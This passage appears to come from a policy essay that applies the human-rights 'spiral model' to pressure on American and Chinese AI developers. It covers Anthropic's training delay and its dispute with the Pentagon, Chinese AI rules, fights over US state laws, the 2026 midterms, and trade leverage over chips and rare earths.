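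Resignations have a drawback for people who want change. In October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. If they all left, the companies might find it harder to recruit, but they would also lose the employees most likely to object to a dangerous decision or report it.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more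 than 100 others.

Anthropic's delay of its next model is a real change in conduct, and it came nine months after the company said that acting alone made little sense. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial". He said that no particular incident had prompted it. The timing suggests that criticism played some part, since more than 100 protesters had gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of its listing, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months. The November campaign probably did not start the change, though, because Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, before the statement and the protest. Some staff had also resigned before then, and their resignations might have helped to start it.

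Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not punish the company for delaying, which weakens the claim that a listed company can't afford to delay. The rise does not show that they rewarded caution, because Nolan also reports weekend rumours of a breakthrough at Anthropic in defeating encryption. Investors might also react differently to a year-long delay. A listing does add one form of pressure, because shareholders can sue a public company that misleads them about something important, which could include its safety.

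### Asking for laws that bind everyone

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, describes a strategy close to the last step of the corporate spiral. In what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts a careful practice and uses market pressure to get its competitors to copy it. When a candidate accepts a job because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

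Amodei has an interest in saying his strategy worked, but the order of events gives him some support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees, and Amodei says the White House accord recommended similar steps to the industry. But Anthropic's example can also encourage companies to weaken their commitments. Anthropic and at least one other company have weakened their commitments to pause, and any competitor that wants to do the same can now use Anthropic's arguments.

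Amodei also wants legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on both the overall pace of development and recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. In June, Anthropic had already called for giving officials the power to prevent or discourage the release of models that might well cause a catastrophe, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

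One of these proposals gives a rough idea of how much competition restrains the company. Amodei suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Acting alone, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait it would like the law to require of everyone. Part of the difference may be that it wants to test the idea first.

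In June, OpenAI published a proposal for federal rules that would make the government's testing centre the main institution for evaluating frontier models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, objects that the proposal presents its requirements as a list, although the most important ones depend on earlier steps that OpenAI does not mention. If Congress adopted the list without those steps, companies would have duties that nobody could yet enforce.

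A company that promotes a norm also gets to influence what the norm requires. In *Norm Contestation in the BHR Field*, a study of business and human rights, Ogunranti (2024) argues that companies remain hard to hold to account because they have so much influence over the standards. He finds that they promote, oppose and sabotage norms. The same suspicion is reasonable about AI, because a large developer could favour rules that it can afford and a smaller competitor can't. But a rule is not necessarily bad because a company proposed it. Legislators can ask whether the rule would require the company to do anything it does not already do, as a mandatory 60-day waiting period would.

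In Deitelhoff and Wolf's account, a company has usually accepted the burden of a norm before it tries to impose that burden on its rivals. Anthropic called for binding rules only months after it gave up the commitment to pause, which made its appeal less convincing. The November delay restores some of its credibility because the company now bears a burden that its competitors do not.

### When a government wants looser limits

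In 2026 the United States Defense Department pressed Anthropic to accept fewer limits on the use of its models, although most accounts of corporate responsibility assume that governments push companies towards better conduct or leave them alone. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the department would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed.

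The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. It restricts the use of Anthropic's models by the armed forces, and by defence contractors in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged this in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic said it was considering its next step.

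The department can argue that an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, while a software supplier does not. A general might also reasonably want to know that a tool will work when he needs it. But the department could have bought from someone else. By discouraging other companies from using Anthropic's models in defence work, it made Anthropic's limits cost the company far more than one contract.

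Anthropic kept its two limits through the negotiations, which suggests that even a very powerful customer cannot always make a developer give way. Anthropic could afford to refuse, since the contract was worth about 0.25% of what it later raised by selling shares. A smaller developer, or one that depended on military work, might have given in privately, with no lawsuit to make the dispute public. The dispute could also lead Anthropic's competitors to give in quietly, since they now know what may happen to a developer that refuses.

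Anthropic's case suggests that outside pressure does not always favour compliance. Shell's critics wanted it to stand up to the Nigerian government, but Shell said that this was not a company's place. Anthropic, by contrast, resisted its own government over a limit that matches the norm of keeping humans in control of weapons. People who want developers to keep such limits may have to protect them from the state as well as put pressure on them.

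### Chinese developers

Chinese companies face many of the same groups, but their own government matters most to them. It can block them from launching a service, and they have little chance of overturning such a decision in court. The table is partly inferred from these differences because Chinese developers publish less about their decisions.

| Source of pressure | American developers | Chinese developers |
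|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Well-known brands, easy to leave | Mostly domestic users; foreigners can run open-weight models without the company |
| Business customers | Want reliable and secure models | Similar, but some foreign buyers distrust Chinese suppliers |
| Staff | Can resign and criticise in public | Public criticism is riskier |
| Investors | Anthropic is now listed | Z.ai has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 |
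| Courts | Families, states and companies sue | Little protection against the government |
| Home government | Sends mixed signals about safety | Clear demands on political content, fewer on catastrophic risk |

Foreign pressure can still reach companies in places where they want customers. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how its chatbot handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority blocked the service. Much as Nike had, DeepSeek denied responsibility; it did not argue that privacy was unimportant. But blocking an app does little to restrict an open-weight model, which Italians can download elsewhere.

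A campaign like the one that worked on Nike would therefore have little effect on DeepSeek or Z.ai. If Beijing required companies to test for weapons risks, most would probably comply quickly, because they already file the results of other tests. But they would also find it much harder than Anthropic did to refuse a government demand to drop a safeguard.

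## Does it matter that one AI power is a democracy and the other is not?

Chinese developers answer mainly to the Chinese government, so their conduct depends heavily on what that government wants and whose advice it takes. American developers also have to deal with judges, voters and state legislatures. The revised spiral model treats regime type as a major reason why some states keep their human rights promises and others do not. Risse and colleagues included both China and the United States in the 2013 book, and the United States was harder for the theory to explain.

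### Why democracy counts for so much

Foreign critics can embarrass a government, but they cannot sue it in its own courts or vote it out. Citizens of a democracy can do both, and a treaty their government has ratified helps them do so. A lawyer can cite it to a judge, a journalist can compare it with what happens in the prisons, and an opposition party can promise to keep it. The same treaty helps citizens of a dictatorship less, because judges take orders from the ruling party and journalists may go to prison for writing about it.

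Beth Simmons surveys the statistical research on whether ratifying human rights treaties improves compliance in *From ratification to compliance* (2013), chapter 3 of the book. Ratification tends to help where people can use the treaty at home, through fairly independent courts and organised groups. Eric Neumayer, for example, found in *Do International Human Rights Treaties Improve Respect for Human Rights?* (2005) that ratification improved respect for human rights more in more democratic countries and in those whose citizens took part in more international organisations. In the harshest autocracies, ratification made no difference or violations increased.

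Simmons's own explanation, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), is that people mobilise when they have both a motive and a chance of success. Their expected gain is roughly the value of the rights they lack multiplied by the probability of winning them. To use invented numbers, suppose the missing rights are worth 9 points in a dictatorship and a campaign has a 5% chance of success, for an expected gain of 0.45. In a stable democracy the chance might be 70%, but people already have most of their rights and have only 1 point left to gain, so the expected gain is 0.7. In a country between the two, with 6 points to gain and a 40% chance, it is 2.4. The gain is largest in the middle case, which matches what Simmons found for the UN convention against torture. Ratification was followed by improvement mainly in countries that were partly democratic or in transition, and had no clear effect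 in stable democracies or stable dictatorships.

Democracy also seems to reduce repression only above a certain level. In *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights* (2004), Christian Davenport and David Armstrong found that small steps towards democracy made little difference to repression until a country was already fairly democratic.

All these studies rely on scores that researchers derive from the yearly reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that the people who write these reports had become stricter over the decades, which would hide some real improvement. On average, democracies are also richer and have fewer civil wars, and statistical controls only partly separate the effects of those advantages from the effects of elections and courts.

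### The United States and torture

The United States ratified the convention against torture in 1994 and made torture committed abroad a federal crime, so in the model's terms the norm against torture had prescriptive status. Chapter 8, Sikkink's *The United States and torture* (2013), examines how the government came to break that norm after the attacks of September 2001 and what made it stop.

US officials redefined torture instead of defending it. A Justice Department memo of August 2002 set the threshold for physical torture at pain as intense as that of organ failure or death. Under that definition, the CIA could waterboard prisoners, which makes them feel that they are drowning, while the president kept saying that the United States did not torture. SB 53 permits an AI developer to do much the same by raising its own danger threshold before it releases a model.

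Much of the resistance came from inside the state. Alberto Mora, the navy's chief lawyer, objected to the methods approved for the prison at Guantánamo Bay, and the defence secretary withdrew the harshest of them in January 2003. In April 2004 American news organisations published photographs of soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Two months later Jack Goldsmith, then head of the office that had written the memo, withdrew it. Senator John McCain, who had been tortured as a prisoner in Vietnam, persuaded the Senate by 90 votes to 9 to ban cruel treatment of detainees, and the ban became law in 2005. The Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that a basic provision of the Geneva Conventions protected captured members of al-Qaeda. President Obama ended the CIA's programme in January 2009, two days after he took office.

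Foreign governments and human rights organisations criticised the policy throughout, and in 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence over the kidnapping of a cleric in Milan. Sikkink gives this foreign pressure less weight than the domestic opposition, because the United States depended so little on its critics. But the two are hard to separate completely, because the Supreme Court relied on an international treaty and so gave force to a norm that foreigners could not enforce.

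The domestic institutions were slow, though. Voters re-elected President Bush six months after the Abu Ghraib photographs were published, and no senior official went to prison for the policy. A later president could have revoked Obama's order until Congress wrote the order's main limit on interrogation into law in 2015. Donald Trump campaigned the following year on bringing waterboarding back, but did not do so in office.

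A new president can revoke AI policy made by executive order. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. California's SB 53 is harder to undo because it is a statute. Governor Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and a successor who disliked the law would need the legislature to repeal it.

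### China's tactical concessions

Katrin Kinzelbach's *Resisting the power of human rights* (2013, chapter 9 of the book) follows China's response to its critics in the two decades after the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. China had ratified the convention against torture in 1988. It made further concessions under pressure but never reached the stage where its officials stopped disputing what the norm required.

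Most of these concessions were in words. In 1991 the government published its first white paper on human rights, which accepted the idea of rights but put the right to subsistence first. It signed the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but had not ratified it when Kinzelbach wrote. In 2004 it added a sentence on human rights to the constitution, but Chinese courts do not use the constitution to strike down laws.

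Meanwhile, Chinese diplomats worked to prevent formal criticism. Nearly every year from 1990, Western governments proposed a resolution on China in the UN Commission on Human Rights, and China usually won a vote to take no action before members could debate the text. The one time this failed, in 1995, the resolution lost by a single vote. Beijing offered private "dialogues" on human rights instead, and several European governments accepted and stopped sponsoring resolutions. The talks went on for years, and because they were private, campaigners had little to quote from them.

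At home, the Chinese government removed the people who might have used its promises against it. The writer Liu Xiaobo helped draft Charter 08, a call for constitutional government that cited China's own commitments. A court sentenced him to 11 years in prison in December 2009. The spiral depends on concessions giving domestic groups more room to organise, but in China, each time these groups began to gain that room, they lost it again.

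Domestic pressure has still occasionally changed Chinese policy. In March 2003 Sun Zhigang, a graphic designer in Guangzhou, died from a beating after the police detained him for not carrying a residence permit. A local newspaper investigated, and three legal scholars petitioned the national legislature to review the rules under which the police had held him. In June the government abolished that system of detention. But one of the scholars, Xu Zhiyong, went on to organise a citizens' movement that could demand more reforms, and the government punished him for it. Courts have since sent him to prison twice, the second time for 14 years.

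### Are stable democracies easy or hard to shame?

The book is inconsistent on this question. According to its introduction, shaming should work especially well on stable democracies, because they claim to believe in the norm and their citizens can hold them to it, but according to its conclusion, they are among the states that shaming influences least.

Part of the disagreement arises because the statistics measure how much a state's conduct improves, while the introduction is about which kind of pressure a democracy responds to when it does break a norm. A stable democracy that rarely tortures has little room to improve, so it will seem unresponsive in the statistics even if shame is one reason for its good record.

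The effect of shaming also depends on who does it. In the torture case, foreign criticism achieved little directly, while American lawyers, reporters, senators and judges achieved a good deal. The introduction and the conclusion can both be right if the introduction refers to shaming by an audience at home and the conclusion to shaming from abroad. Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008), a study of 145 countries, found that governments often responded to public criticism selectively, improving some political rights, such as the conduct of elections, while killings and torture continued and sometimes increased.

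Even a democracy is hard to shame when its own public accepts the government's excuse. After 2001, American officials answered criticism of harsh interrogation by arguing that it would prevent another attack, and many voters were persuaded or at least did not punish them at the polls. The equivalent argument in AI is that safety rules would let China win. If most Americans believed it, criticism of a lax policy would work poorly at home as well as abroad. Opinion polls and the November 2026 elections give some evidence of how far this scope condition holds in the United States.

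### Norms that restrain companies

Human rights norms take power away from the government that accepts them. If Beijing stopped jailing critics, the Communist Party would lose one of the ways it stays in power. Most AI safety norms restrain companies instead. Requiring developers to test for biological weapons risks does not weaken the Party politically, and the Party has more power than any American agency to impose such a rule. On this argument, autocracy should be a much smaller obstacle to AI safety than to human rights, and might even help.

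The argument depends on the norm. The attitudes in the table are inferred from what an authoritarian government would lose by accepting each norm.

| Norm | Whom it restrains | Likely attitude of an authoritarian government |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for weapons risks | Developers | Willing, unless testing slows growth too much |
| Report incidents to the regulator | Developers | Willing, since it wants the information |
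| Publish incidents and test results | Developers and regulators | Reluctant, because failures embarrass officials |
| Keep humans in control of military decisions | The state | Willing to promise, unwilling to allow checks |
| Do not use AI for mass surveillance | The state | Opposed |

Democratic governments can also dislike norms that restrain them, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons showed. But Anthropic could sue its government, which a company in a non-democracy could not expect to do in the same way.

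Chinese practice partly supports the argument. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a collection of short expert comments on both countries, counts dozens of binding and non-binding Chinese documents on generative AI, while the American government has mostly relied on older laws. In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate a human companion, including a requirement that a person take over the conversation if a user threatens suicide. In the United States, Character.AI restricted teenagers' use of its service only after bereaved families had sued.

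Chinese courts and arbitrators have restrained companies too. In Hangzhou, a company told a man who checked the quality of a language model's output that AI could now do much of his work. It offered him a lower-paid job and dismissed him when he refused. A court found the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation. In a similar case, a Beijing arbitration commission held that adopting AI was the employer's business decision, so the employer could not treat it as an unforeseeable change in circumstances. The ChinaFile contributor who describes these rulings links them to the Party's interest in social stability, since AI threatens the entry-level office jobs that lead young people into the middle class.

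But the Party also wants growth, and this has softened its rules. The regulator's first draft of the measures on generative AI, in April 2023, required everything a model generated to be true and accurate, which no developer could have achieved. In the final version three months later, after criticism from companies and academics, the regulator asked developers to take effective steps to improve accuracy and exempted models that a company does not offer to the public. The government's legislative plans included a general AI law for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025.

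China has had the power to impose strict rules on frontier risks for several years but has mainly issued guidance. Having no political reason to resist a norm is evidently not enough to make a government adopt it. Someone also has to persuade the leadership that the danger is serious, and fewer people are free to try that in an autocracy.

An authoritarian government can also be slow to learn that a company has broken a rule. In 2008 the dairy company Sanlu sold infant formula containing melamine, an industrial chemical that makes watered-down milk appear richer in protein. Sanlu told officials in its home city at the beginning of August, days before the Beijing Olympics, but they did not pass the report up for more than a month. Beijing acted in September, after a New Zealand company that owned part of Sanlu alerted New Zealand's government, which raised the matter directly. Six babies died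 and about 300,000 fell ill. The courts then imposed harsher punishments than a Western court would have, including two executions. They also jailed Zhao Lianhai, the father of a sick child, who had organised other parents to demand compensation.

Food safety norms, like AI safety norms, restrain companies without threatening anyone's hold on power. China's leaders had good reason to enforce food safety, but lower officials had reasons to stay quiet. People in democracies have hidden dangerous products too, but reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers there can make a living by exposing them. For AI, a delay in exposing the danger could matter more than the eventual punishment, because people can copy a dangerous model's weights within hours.

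### The fight over American state laws

Since 2025, the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Supporters of safety rules who failed to get them passed in Washington went to state capitals instead, somewhat as activists in the boomerang model take a blocked complaint abroad. Congress could end this strategy through preemption, which means passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

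The case for preemption has some merit. A frontier model is the same product in every state, so fifty sets of rules would multiply the paperwork without making the model any safer, and California would in practice legislate for people who cannot vote there. Opponents answer that the administration wants to remove state rules without replacing them with comparable federal ones.

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans put into a large tax and spending bill in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. New York's legislature had passed the first version of the RAISE Act weeks before. The administration then turned to federal funding. CSIS notes that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding on funding, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to look into whether state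 laws interfered with its work. The December 2025 order that set up the task force to sue states also outlined limits on federal funds for states with "onerous" AI laws.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law. Its short recommendations would preempt existing and future state laws in favour of a light national standard. CSIS argues that Congress should copy the states instead, because they have already tried several approaches and shown that the modest ones can pass. Michigan and Massachusetts are discussing similar bills.

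The administration also changed its position in response to events. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of allowing models to be released only after developers had proved them safe. According to CSIS, this was the first time the administration had considered government review before release. The June order made that review voluntary.

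### Polls, money and the midterm elections

About half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and about a tenth were more excited than concerned, according to the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Pew's surveys in the two previous years had nearly the same result. A worried public is probably less receptive to the argument that rules would make the United States lose its lead, although Pew did not mention rules or China in its question.

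Polls like these record what people say when asked, but they are weaker evidence of whether a voter would abandon a party over AI. A person can also be concerned about AI without ever having thought about a catastrophe. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties talked during the campaign about job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. A new Congress could respond to all three without doing anything about catastrophic risk.

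The industry had prepared for the elections by funding campaign groups. Leading the Future, a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules.

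This spending points to a weakness in applying the regime-type condition to AI. The spiral model was developed for human rights abuses such as torture, and torturers do not usually finance election campaigns. In a democracy, the companies that an AI safety rule would restrain have the same right to organise as the people demanding the rule, and far more money. Both sides can also use the courts, whether a family is suing a developer or a developer is suing a state.

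The industry's spending seems to have achieved little in November. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), by the newsletter Transformer, judged that the industry's groups did poorly and groups favouring safety did well. It also thought AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so legislators can hardly treat the result as a mandate on AI. The industry's losses may partly reflect a bad year for Republicans.

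According to the same analysis, strong AI legislation is much more likely than before, but it still needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. The most plausible route is a bargain in which the administration and the companies get preemption of state laws and Democrats get a stricter federal standard than the White House wanted. That might not be progress, because a national law with weak duties would replace Illinois's compulsory audits before the first one took place. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas in any case, and a congressional committee can make a developer's executives testify without the president's approval.

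### Whom do Chinese leaders listen to?

Public opinion matters in China too, but nobody can use it to win a new majority. Policy depends on who has access to the senior leaders and what the people with that access want. According to Asia Society, Xi Jinping has deliberately divided responsibility for AI so that no colleague controls all of it.

Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the Party commission that oversees the internet regulator, so the regulator's warnings can reach Xi through few intermediaries. The regulator's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, which helps explain why the pre-launch assessments deal so much with political content. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees economic planning and technology, and people who want AI to raise growth are more likely to go through him. The foreign ministry represents China at international meetings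 on AI, but it lacks the technical staff to evaluate a model and cannot give orders to the planning, industry or security agencies.

Scientists and scholars fill some of that gap. The foreign ministry relies on a Tsinghua University institute led by Xue Lan, who also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, has signed joint statements with Western scientists calling for red lines. Asia Society finds that several of these experts have influence inside the system, although none has formal authority to negotiate.

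Legal scholars have gone further and written whole laws. ChinaFile describes three drafts, from the China University of Political Science and Law, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Nanjing University. They disagree about who should pay when AI causes harm:

- Under the first, the provider of a general model is fully liable along with the business that used it, if the provider knew or should have known about the misuse. Open-source models get exemptions.
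- The Academy's draft makes providers prove that they were not at fault, and holds developers liable for specific failures such as inadequate safety testing.
- Nanjing's draft divides liability among developers, providers and users according to their fault, their control and their contribution to the harm.

The Academy's draft would also protect employees who report safety problems, and a company that retaliated would face a penalty of at least twelve months' wages. A rule like that could have helped in the Sanlu case if the officials who received the report had acted on it.

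Nobody knows whether these scholars' drafts of a general AI law will be enacted. There is a precedent in privacy law. Zhang Xinbao of Renmin University led an expert draft in 2019 and took part in the process that produced the official law two years later, which resembles his draft in some respects. But privacy already had the leadership's attention, while the general AI law has slipped down the agenda. The contributor who describes the drafts expects them to influence narrower rules first.

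Companies also have influence. In February 2025 Xi invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a televised meeting with leading entrepreneurs. Firms can also be slow to cooperate. A national data agency created in 2023 began listing the data that large technology companies hold, and Asia Society reports that the effort met resistance because the data are commercially valuable. The Party could overcome such resistance, but doing so would do some harm to firms it wants to succeed.

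Independent advocacy is the weakest channel. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation into food delivery apps, which set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and had accidents. Readers were outraged. In July 2021 seven government agencies told the platforms not to set riders' targets by the strictest algorithm, and rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 included protections for workers. Between the article and these rules, the police detained Chen Guojiang, a Beijing rider who had built a network of thousands of riders to share advice and complain about the platforms, and he spent almost a year in custody.

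As with Sun Zhigang, the government took up the complaint and moved against the person organising around it. A Chinese campaign on AI safety could probably publish research and advise officials. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers, already does both. But a campaign could not safely gather a hundred protesters outside a developer's office or back candidates against the officials who ignored it. Since 2017 foreign charities have had to find an official Chinese sponsor and register with the police, so support from abroad would make a group more vulnerable.

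Expert advice may be enough while the leadership is undecided, since a few respected scientists can change a minister's mind faster than a lobbying campaign can change a vote in Congress. It helps much less once the leadership has chosen growth over caution, because advisers who depend on access cannot easily tell the public that the government has rejected their advice.

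## How exposed are the United States and China to outside pressure?

Campaigners in China risk prison, and those in the United States have to wait for elections and court cases. Pressure from other countries could partly compensate for these limits, if either government is exposed to it. *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013) argues that material vulnerability (to costs) and social vulnerability (to lost standing) matter most in combination. North Korea and Zimbabwe were materially weak, but their rulers cared little what their critics thought of them. China did care, but it used its wealth to protect its reputation.

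### Why one kind of exposure is rarely enough

A ruler who does not want his critics' approval can shift the harm from sanctions onto the population and blame foreigners for it. Robert Mugabe described Western sanctions on Zimbabwe as Britain's revenge for the land he had taken from white farmers. When the Commonwealth prolonged Zimbabwe's suspension in December 2003, he withdrew the country from the organization.

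A rich government can also deter criticism by punishing the country it comes from. China froze political contacts with Norway after the Nobel committee in Oslo gave the imprisoned writer Liu Xiaobo the 2010 peace prize, even though the Norwegian government had not chosen the winner. Norwegian salmon also lost much of its share of the Chinese market. Norway restored relations in December 2016 by promising not to support actions that undermined China's "core interests".

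The book's description of the two weak states is a little too simple, though. Mugabe wanted the support of other southern African governments and mostly kept it. North Korea offered in 2014 to let a UN human rights investigator visit while other states were proposing to refer its leaders to the International Criminal Court. Both governments cared about some audience or some kind of disgrace. Social vulnerability therefore has to be measured against a particular group, because a government that ignores one group may be quite sensitive to another.

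### Clark's test of UN criticism

Chapter 7 of the book, Ann Marie Clark's *The normative context of human rights criticism* (2013), tests whether criticism works better on states that have already made a commitment. Clark compared the human rights records of many countries over time, looking at what happened after the UN Commission on Human Rights criticised a government. Improvement was more likely to follow if the state had ratified the relevant treaties. This supports the spiral model, in which a signature matters mainly because critics can use it later.

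This result is hard to apply to great powers, partly because the Commission mostly criticised weaker states. Its members were governments with allies to protect, and China usually blocked debate on its own record. James Lebovic and Erik Voeten also found in *The Cost of Shame* (2009) that countries condemned by the Commission afterwards received less lending from the World Bank and similar institutions. Some of the apparent effect of shame may therefore come from losing loans that neither the United States nor China needs.

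Clark's result depends on an earlier commitment, which frontier AI also lacks. The closest thing to a binding international text is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy. The United States signed it under President Biden but has not ratified it, and China is not a party. No UN body reviews states' conduct on frontier AI and names those that fall short. Clark's finding is a reason to want even a weak treaty, since later critics could cite it, but the finding cannot be used to predict how a government will respond to criticism over a norm it never accepted.

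### Chips and the machines that make them

China's clearest material weakness is in advanced AI chips. American companies design most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory they need. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters was in the United States and about 15% in China.

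The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. Its stated aim was to slow China's military use of AI, and no administration has publicly offered to sell China more chips if Chinese developers tested their models better. The Trump administration has also used the controls to bargain and to raise money. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. It allowed them again in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 in return for 25%. The United States has since tightened its chip restrictions, just before the two presidents met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

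China responded to the controls by putting more money into its own chip industry and discouraging companies from buying the H20, and it conceded nothing on AI safety. In July 2025, after American legislators had proposed that exported chips should be able to report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a backdoor. The episode is a discouraging sign for a verified agreement. Chips that can prove their location would help two governments check each other's promises about large training runs, but Beijing first encountered the idea as a way for Washington to catch smugglers.

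The supply of chipmaking machines is even more concentrated. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of some older equipment. The restrictions were expensive for the companies. China accounted for 36% of ASML's sales in 2024, much of it from older equipment that Dutch law still allowed.

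### Rare earths

The United States is most clearly exposed in rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons, disk drives and factory machinery. The International Energy Agency estimated that in 2024 China refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets and made 94% of the most common type of rare-earth magnet.

In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, in response to American tariffs. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May because it could not get enough magnets. In October China announced much wider controls, which covered even foreign products that contained small amounts of Chinese material. It would review exports for making advanced chips, or for AI research with potential military uses, case by case. China's export controls now covered AI, but for the same reason as American controls, to restrain a rival's armed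 forces and industry.

The threat worked within a month, when the two presidents made a deal in South Korea. Washington cut a tariff and suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. That was too optimistic, since at the Beijing summit in May 2026 the White House was still asking for help with shortages of minerals such as yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. The leaders reached no specific agreement on the subject, according to fnnews (2026).

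Both governments now seem to want to avoid another round of tariffs and export controls. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, concluded that preserving the truce was the priority for both in May, when they announced no new measures of either kind. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) adds that Beijing, facing economic problems at home, hoped to prevent new American tariffs and export controls. A government that works this hard to avoid such measures is materially vulnerable to them, even if its economy is large.

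### Markets, money and electricity

Among the major sources of outside pressure, only the European Union's rules for access to its market were designed partly for AI safety. The AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer or remove its model from a market of about 450 million people. But Washington can punish Europe for using these powers. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four other people from entering the United States, accusing them of censorship over rules for online platforms. That dispute was not about frontier models, but Commission officials will remember it when they consider a large fine on an American developer.

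Capital flows give the United States some power over China. Since January 2025, American investors have had to report, and in some cases avoid, investments in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI. Foreign investors have much less power over American developers. Gulf funds have put billions of dollars into these developers, but the Gulf governments mainly wanted access to chips and data centres in return. Anthropic raised $81 billion from its share sale, so it is unlikely to need any one foreign fund.

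Norway's experience shows how awkward it is for a middle power to use its investments to exert pressure. Its sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and for years sold holdings on ethical grounds. In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament suspended these sales while the government reviewed the rules. The finance minister had warned that the fund might otherwise have to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies, on which its returns depend.

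Energy gives other countries less leverage. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and it imports oil mainly for transport and industry, so an oil embargo would hardly affect its data centres. American developers are more exposed because they are short of power and equipment. Germany's Siemens Energy and Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries are two of the three main makers of large gas turbines, which developers want for many new data centres. In March 2025 the Canadian province of Ontario put a 25% surcharge on the electricity it sells to three American states, in protest against US tariffs. It suspended the surcharge the next day, after Trump threatened to double his tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium.

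| Lever | Who holds it | Who is exposed | Use so far | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | China | Restricted since 2022 | Rivalry |
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands, Japan, United States | China directly, American developers through Taiwan | Restricted for China since 2019 | Rivalry |
| Rare earths | China | United States and its allies | Licences since April 2025, wider rules suspended | Retaliation over trade |
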